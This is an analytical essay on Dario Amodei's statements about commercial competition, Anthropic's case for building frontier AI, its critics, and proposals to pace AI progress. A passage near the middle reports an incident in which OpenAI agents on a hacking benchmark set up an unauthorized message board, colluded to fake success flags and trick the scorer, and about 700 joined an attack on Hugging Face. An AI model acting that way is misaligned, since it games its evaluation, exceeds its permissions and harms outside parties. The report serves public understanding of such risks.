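# Dario Amodei on competitive pressure, and Anthropic's case for building frontier AI

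## What Anthropic and Amodei have said about competition since 2023

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that makes the Claude language models. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes it as an AI safety company that Dario and Daniela Amodei founded in 2021 with five others. All seven came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Dario is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

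Dario Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI and left partly because he thought the company paid too little attention to safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Amodei himself puts more weight on trust. He told Chang (2026), in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that disagreements over safety would not have been enough to make him leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he could not work with people when he sensed that their values were not what they claimed.

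A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at the time. Racing means building more capable AI faster than one otherwise would because rivals are doing so. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety work for fear of falling behind.

"Race to the top" is Amodei's name for the opposite, competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He told Chang that some rivals copy good safety work because they admire it, and others follow grudgingly because they would look bad if they didn't. He also says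 the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind, though it is commonly read that way.

### 2023: a public warning and a pitch to investors

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, that rapid progress might trigger "competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". It said it might prefer an AI transition that took centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the outcome it expected. It also held that serious safety research needs frontier models, and conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded researchers could themselves accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology.

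That worry led to two of Anthropic's practices at the time. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had shrunk.

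The reasoning seems to be that releasing something better than anything on the market does much more than an ordinary release to show other companies what is possible and give them a reason to hurry. This is a coherent policy of restraint, but it also means that rivals' releases helped determine when Anthropic released its own models.

Four weeks later the technology news site TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's pitch deck for its Series C funding round. The public knows the deck only through press reports. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces the core of TechCrunch's story, which drew on company documents TechCrunch had obtained. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned a frontier model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would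 be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Training would take on the order of 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), on clusters with tens of thousands of graphics chips.

The story describes that amount of computation as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models, which was probably wrong even then. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. The plan would therefore have brought Anthropic roughly level with OpenAI in computing power alone. The phrase "ten times more capable" was a claim about results, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

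According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", a passage people still quote. Anthropic also told them that models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

How badly does this clash with the March document? Less than it first appears, but it does clash. The sentence is about "companies", in the plural, so it can mean that a small leading group would pull away from newcomers while its members stayed roughly level with one another. A firm could want to belong to that group without wanting to push it forward. But this was a request for billions of dollars, and on either reading the argument to investors is that being near the front in 2025 and 2026 would be worth an enormous amount and that the chance would not come again. That is a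 reason to hurry. In March Anthropic had told the public that it did not want to add to the pace. (Whether the forecast came true is a separate question, for later.)

### The start of 2026

By early 2026 Amodei had described competition as a matter of the company's survival. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing on 17 February 2026, quotes an earlier remark of his about what would happen if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines: "we're just going to lose and stop existing". The words about the sidelines are the reporter's, and the article doesn't say when or on what occasion Amodei made the remark. He might have been defending a product release, a purchase of chips or a refusal to pause, and the remark would mean something different in each case.

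In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that the commercial race between AI companies would keep intensifying, making it increasingly hard for them to focus on the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. He concluded that legislation was necessary. A law applies to every competitor within its jurisdiction, so no company falls behind the others by complying. He also pointed out that Anthropic's system cards, the long risk reports it publishes with each model, take effort that the company could have put into gaining a commercial advantage.

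The best-known admission came a few weeks later, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) dates the conversation to Friday 13 February.

Amodei was discussing productivity, not safety. Patel had brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and gave the company's situation as the reason it could not be fooling itself. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", he said, adding that Anthropic makes things harder for itself through its safety work, of which he thinks it does more than other companies. He said the pressure to survive economically "while also keeping our values" was "just incredible", and that there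 was no time for feeling productive without being so.

In context, Amodei mentioned the pressure as a premise he expected Patel to accept, which makes the claim more credible than a line prepared for critics. He was saying that Anthropic does its safety work despite the pressure, and he did not say that the company had given up any of that work. His comparison with other companies is an impression, and he offered no figures for it.

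Amodei gave figures for the growth he was trying to sustain. Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. It added a few billion dollars more in January 2026 alone.

### Why an error of one year can ruin a company

Much of the interview concerns Patel's question of why Anthropic doesn't buy every chip it can get if Amodei believes that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" is one to three years off. Amodei's answer is his clearest account of how competition affects an AI company from the inside.

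Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so an AI developer must commit to computing power long before the customers who will pay for it arrive. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had about $10 billion in annualized revenue and had to decide how much computing power it would want in late 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that forecast, the company could commit to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

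Amodei said that if revenue came to $800 billion instead of the forecast $1 trillion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save him from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the company would have $250 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would have $100 billion. Amodei's confidence in the technology does little to reduce this risk, because he is unsure how long customers will take to adopt it. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or possibly by as many as five.

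So Anthropic buys less than its most optimistic forecast would justify, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. Amodei accused some rivals of "YOLOing" without having worked out the risks, and said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than they were, though still an amount comparable to the biggest players. Ma reports that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion, while Anthropic had announced a $50 billion American infrastructure programme in November 2025.

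Patel objected that a trillion dollars of computing is worth much more than $300 billion if your competitor is buying a trillion. Amodei agreed that there was some gain but thought the chance of bankruptcy outweighed it.

Fear of ruin therefore limits spending, but the need to keep up with competitors increases it. In a simplified example from Amodei, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion of revenue, of which $1 billion goes on running it, leaving a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company is spending $10 billion to train the next model, so it loses money overall. If it stopped training new models and relied on the existing one, he said, "you don't have any demand because you'll fall behind". In his account, a company must put some of its computing into research, but not all of it, because without revenue it could not raise money to buy more.

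This has an implication for safety that goes beyond Amodei's argument. Once a company has committed to paying for data centres, pausing training for a year would affect its finances in much the same way as a forecast that was off by a year. It would still owe the payments but might not have the revenue it expected. The larger the commitments, the more a voluntary pause would cost, even if the company's leaders wanted one.

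Anthropic at first underestimated its growth. Amodei told Chang in June that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue had then more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace that would multiply it about eightyfold over a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing by October. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, covering the total would take about twelve years of revenue, so the purchases only make sense if fast growth continues.

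### The share offering and the November essay

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models do more and more of its coding and research, including safety research, and that it may become less able to measure how well those models are aligned.

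Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. It gave an example, which EconoTimes highlighted in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic delayed a new frontier model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

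The other passage points in the opposite direction. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The wording is his paraphrase, but it fits what Amodei told Patel in February, when he estimated that coding models already sped up work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and called removing the obstacles to closing the loop one of the company's biggest priorities. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort.

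Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from being sued later, so they list whatever could go wrong, and nearly every company that sells shares warns that it might lose to competitors. A sentence about what safety measures "may" do to revenue is therefore weak evidence by itself. The disclosure of the month's delay is stronger evidence because it is a statement of fact to investors about something the company did.

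In November, Amodei published the essay that the definition of the race to the top comes from. In it, he calls for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, and for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because a leader can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says that Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes, but that its record vindicates the strategy. He adds that the company gave up revenue or large parts of its lead many times for the sake of its mission. In a footnote, he grants that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

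### Three different admissions

These statements contain three separate claims: that commercial pressure exists, that it changes what Anthropic decides, and that Anthropic's lead makes other developers go faster. Someone could accept any one of these and deny the other two.

Few people dispute that the pressure exists. The line about "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and the undated remark about losing and ceasing to exist both support that claim directly, but they don't support any further claim.

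The quotations are much weaker evidence that competitive pressure changes decisions than people tend to assume. The January essay comes closest in tone, but it is a prediction about the whole industry. The month's delay in training and the revenue that Amodei says Anthropic gave up are, by the company's account, cases where it put safety first. Two less famous passages offer better support. One is the 2023 explanation that Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the public state of the art had nearly caught up. The other is the position, in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, that the company will not pace itself unless others do. In both, rivals' actions help determine Anthropic's. Amodei does not name, in any of these statements, a safeguard that the company dropped because a competitor was gaining on it.

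The November 2026 sentence is the only outright statement that Anthropic's lead speeds up others. The 2023 policy of keeping capabilities research private rests on a related fear, but Anthropic then treated acceleration as something to avoid. By 2026, Amodei was treating it as a drawback of a strategy he still defends. The deck's forecast is often quoted alongside this admission, though it concerns the rewards of being ahead, not a leader's effect on the pace of the field. Amodei does not estimate how large the acceleration is. Without some idea of its size, nobody can tell whether the good he claims for the race to the top outweighs it.

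## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he does so while defending the lead. The defence comes partly from *Core views on AI safety* and partly from his essays of 2026, and it has five steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The safety research that matters most needs frontier models.
3. A careful company at the frontier changes what its rivals do.
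4. If democracies stop, authoritarian states will lead.
5. So Anthropic lowers the total risk by taking part, provided it doesn't speed things up too much.

### Somebody will build it

The forecast began with scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's future founders worked out in 2019. These laws describe how a model improves, quite predictably, as developers make it bigger and train it on more data. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was a lot of room for further growth. It added that this view might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its judgment.

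Amodei was much less tentative by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation. He called the idea of stopping it, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable".

Few people dispute that other companies would keep developing AI if Anthropic shut down. It is much less certain that governments would be unable to stop them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. To justify taking part, Anthropic needs only the weaker claim that other companies would continue. But that claim doesn't address timing. One more well-funded company can still make AI arrive sooner, even if it was coming anyway.

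Everyone else in the field can reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged a model's training, "other companies' models would develop all the same", so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu and Amodei may each be right about how little difference one person or one company makes. But if enough people act on the belief that AI is unstoppable, their actions are a large part of why it can't be stopped.

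### Why safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic granted that studying safety only on small, cheap models could have been enough in principle, but gave four reasons why it wasn't in practice.

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticizes and revises its own answers in the light of written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.
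- Researchers worry mostly about future models, so they need to see how safety methods and model behaviour change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

These are good reasons for having access to frontier models, but weaker ones for building the best model in the world. Anthropic said it feared that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company a few months behind the leader would avoid that. Anthropic's better argument for being a developer is that, as well as doing research, somebody has to build an organisation that knows how to put new safety methods into real products quickly, which an academic laboratory can't easily do.

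How much the danger of speeding up AI development should count against these arguments depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic described three scenarios rather than guess. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely, so Anthropic's choices matter much less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in this scenario.

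In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's task would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop developers from building dangerous AI. In a slightly less bleak version, developers would halt progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should assume the pessimistic scenario was possible until it had enough evidence against it.

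This is an unusual thing for an AI company to publish, and it is in some tension with the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. Sounding an alarm only helps if governments can stop AI development. Strong evidence of danger might make them willing to stop it when they aren't now, but then the technology is less inevitable than Amodei's January essay suggests.

Amodei restated the commitment more briefly in November, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say there what would change his mind. He also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, saying that the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than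 he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disagrees with Amodei about much more capable ones, where the pessimistic scenario would apply if it is true at all.

### How one company is supposed to change the others

Recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic are one part of the race to the top. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques, which other developers can adopt without paying for the research, and detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei compares all these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because nobody is directing them.

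Not all of this requires being in front. A published technique is just as useful if it comes from the third-best company. Recruitment is different, because ambitious engineers tend to want to work on the best models, and a rival that keeps losing them has to find out why. A leader can also show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as part of the plan from the beginning. If a company that is behind takes the same precautions, its competitors can say that the precautions are why it's behind. Amodei remarks briefly that a leader pulls harder, and these effects on recruitment and commercial example are plausible reasons why.

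Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example pushes its rivals to race both towards better safety practices and towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because, as Amodei concedes, a company in second place can also spread safety practices, and particularly because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He has a smaller worry that recruits may cite a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the company they turned down a false idea of what matters to candidates.

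The recruitment story is also hard to check because it is Amodei's own observation, and he calls the practice "X" and names no company that copied it. Even if the story is accurate, recruitment pressure probably works best for practices that burden a company much less than losing good engineers would, such as publishing a risk report, rather than practices that would put it months behind. Amodei doesn't rely on example for the more demanding practices. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

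### From carrying on carefully to slowing down

Until 2026, Anthropic argued for building AI carefully and asking governments for fairly light rules. In June of that year, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he no longer thought light rules were enough. He had favored them earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

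The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then convinced Amodei that AI now had consequences for national security. He proposed rules modelled on those for aviation. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and governments could block models that failed.

Mythos is a good example of what Anthropic hoped for in 2023, because a developer at the frontier found strong evidence of a danger and could bring it to governments. But Anthropic also built the dangerous capability. Whether the world was better off depends on how soon someone else would have built the same thing and how they would have handled it.

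In September Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. Second, he cited an incident at OpenAI.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and had to capture a "flag" to prove it had succeeded. One agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Within a few hours more than 50 other agents were using it, and they soon found a way to generate the flags without doing the hacking. They wrongly believed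 that the automatic scorer would reject obvious cheating, so they tried to trick it.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most often to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents ended their own attempts in order to collect information for the others. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages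 and files.

The investigators rarely saw signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the attack got.

Amodei thought that within 6–12 months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own and depends on how fast capabilities grow, but the investigation does support the part about coordination, which is the less familiar danger. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

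Amodei argues that developers would have had no good use for the extra time if they had slowed down in 2023, when people first asked for a slowdown. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to a significant degree, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine and says even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

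This differs from his position in January, when he objected that a substantial slowdown couldn't be done. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps he doesn't count a limited slowdown as substantial. The bacteria comparison also complicates the older case for frontier research. If researchers could learn so little about the worst dangers from the models of 2023, then much of the value of being at the frontier lay in reaching models worth studying, and somebody had to advance capabilities to reach them.

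### The plan for pacing

Amodei's September plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
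- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed on its own to the embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). No company can carry out the coordination steps alone, and even a willing group would have to define what it was agreeing to. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has no standard for "paced" development. The term could mean a limit on what models can do, or on how companies divide computing power between running current models and developing new ones. They also say the science of verifying such promises is at an early stage.

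The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton sets out in some detail:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
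3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, the kind that needs no human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes him saying that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

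Anthropic has begun to follow a mild version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times noted. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, but it also shows how little one company can slow down alone if it wants to stay ahead, because two such delays would use up a three-month lead.

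### How dangerous is a Chinese lead?

In the September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

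Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It's unclear what a lead would consist of, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and either advantage might disappear with the next release. A lead is dangerous when it changes what one country can do to another, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair. A better model also doesn't by itself supply the minerals, factories and trained engineers that drones require.

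Bauschard also objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes the Chinese state will keep control of its own AI. He warns, too, that an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, because Beijing might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

Amodei considers both that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI and that they might keep it, so the charge of inconsistency isn't quite fair. His contrast with American companies that are "carefully preventing" such risks is weaker, because the essay's main example of misaligned AI comes from an American company.

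Amodei could give a better answer than the one about drones to the question of what a lead means. If AI systems are starting to do AI research, a small lead in the models that do that research could grow into a large lead in many fields at once, including manufacturing and weapons, so a few months might matter a great deal. This follows from his own account of recursive self-improvement, though it depends on how fast the process runs and how much factories and energy supplies slow it down.

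Amodei's most practical answer is that democracies can pursue safety and still keep ahead. Stanton reports that his November essay proposes combining careful regulation at home with measures to hold China back. These measures include export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, protection for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. If the controls work, the democracies' lead grows and they can slow down more without losing it, which is better than treating China as a reason never to slow down.

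It doesn't answer the worry about provocation, and may make it worse. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei proposed slowing AI down and asked Washington to withhold chips in the same essay. China's foreign ministry dismissed his call for pacing as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer think this response reflects present hostility more than a settled position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. There has already been some cooperation. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

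Even if a Chinese lead would be dangerous, that is only a reason for some American company to stay ahead, and OpenAI and Google could do that without Anthropic. The case for Anthropic in particular also depends on the claim that it makes its rivals more careful. Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI first, but the China argument has much the same form, with countries in place of companies.

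### Which parts are questions of fact

Most of the argument is empirical, though nobody can settle parts of it yet. It raises causal questions about whether other companies would have reached the same capabilities without Anthropic, how much later they would have done so, and whether rivals adopted a practice because Anthropic had it first. Researchers can test which safety findings carry over from small models to large ones. The China premise includes forecasts about military power and how Beijing would respond to falling behind.

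Other parts of the case are value judgements. Amodei thinks stopping AI would be infeasible and also undesirable, partly because AI might cure diseases. He writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone could accept all his forecasts about medicine and still prefer a slower cure to a higher chance of catastrophe. People who agree about what China would do with a lead in AI can also disagree about how much extra risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to prevent that lead.

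Amodei's standard is also a value judgement. He wants Anthropic to reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". By that standard, a company may do something dangerous if others would otherwise do it more dangerously. Many people reject that kind of reasoning in other settings, or would accept it only from someone the public had authorized to take the risk. Karpf's question of who should set the pace is partly about whether such reasoning is acceptable, and better measurements of Anthropic's effect on its rivals wouldn't answer it.

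## The critics' case that Anthropic speeds up the race

Amodei judges Anthropic by whether the world is safer with the company than without it. Many of his critics accept that test and think Anthropic fails it. They say it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, and that the restraint it offers in return keeps shrinking. Some of these critics used to be allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent people in AI safety broke openly with the company in the run-up to its share offering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

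### Everyone involved gains from speed

Within weeks of Anthropic publishing *Core views on AI safety*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak pointed out in a note titled *Anthropic* that the company had written nothing about anyone's incentives. He argued that its founders, funders, employees and former employees, and the organisation itself, would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. If Anthropic meant to hold back anyway, he wrote, "that claim needs extended justification". He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work.

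The note, which he last updated on 7 April 2023, quotes Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought Anthropic's plan came down to trusting its leaders to be more careful than everybody else. He could barely tell their moral character from that of the leaders of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had put $500 million into Anthropic. Without trust in its leaders, he wrote, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

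Anthropic's best answer is its structure, but that structure and its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth help less than they seem to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, can elect most of its board. The trust has chosen directors including Jay Kreps, a software founder, and Reed Hastings of Netflix, and Anthropic praised both for their experience in building large companies. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely motive, but shares promised to charity are also worth more if Anthropic wins, so the founders have the same reason to hurry as they would without the pledge.

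None of this proves that Anthropic has sped up the race. Matuschak's point is about the burden of proof, and it has become stronger as the company has grown. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading.

### From GPT-3 to Claude 3

Other critics begin with the years Anthropic's founders spent at OpenAI. They call the founders moderate accelerationists, meaning people who talked about caution but repeatedly chose the course that made AI advance faster.

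Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders published their scaling laws openly. OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale that June.

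The critics have some evidence that nobody else was about to do this. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders declined until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao reports that Chinese investors also held back until ChatGPT showed there was money to be made. If that is right, the claim that "somebody will build it" was much less true in 2019 than it is now, and Amodei's team helped make it true.

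One of two decent replies is that waiting would have created a "hardware overhang". If developers had held off while chips became cheaper, a latecomer could have scaled up very suddenly, leaving everyone less time to adjust. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and was later a trustee of Anthropic, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real. The critics answer that buying chips in bulk gives chipmakers a reason to produce more, which partly restores the overhang.

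The stronger reply is that a rival's product, ChatGPT, set off the boom. OpenAI released it in November 2022, after Amodei's group had left and while Anthropic was still holding back the first Claude, passing up a chance to go first. The founders' record at OpenAI is good evidence about their instincts before 2021, but it doesn't show that Anthropic itself sped up the field.

In March 2024 Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and reported that the largest, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Several people in the safety community objected that Anthropic was not supposed to do that.

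Anthropic had said in writing only that it kept most of its capabilities research private and aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The stronger promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The essayist Gwern Branwen got much the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. On that account, Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to advance the frontier.

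These are listeners' memories of informal talks, so it's hard to say whether Amodei made a commitment or described a plan. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the matter as settled and accuses Anthropic's leaders of violating the fundamental promise behind the company. Claude 3 alone is weak evidence of a broken commitment, because it was somewhat better than a public model that was already a year old, and that may not count as "meaningfully" advancing anything. In October 2024, though, Anthropic became the first leading developer to offer a model that could operate a computer, which is harder to describe as waiting for another developer to go first.

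A company could have meant both what Moskovitz heard and what the pitch deck said about companies too far ahead to catch, though the two look like opposites. Suppose two developers keep better models in reserve than they sell. A newcomer who would have to spend $10 billion to catch up can expect both to cut prices or release what they were holding back, so the newcomer never starts. The leaders would then be out of reach without either ever launching the best model on the market.

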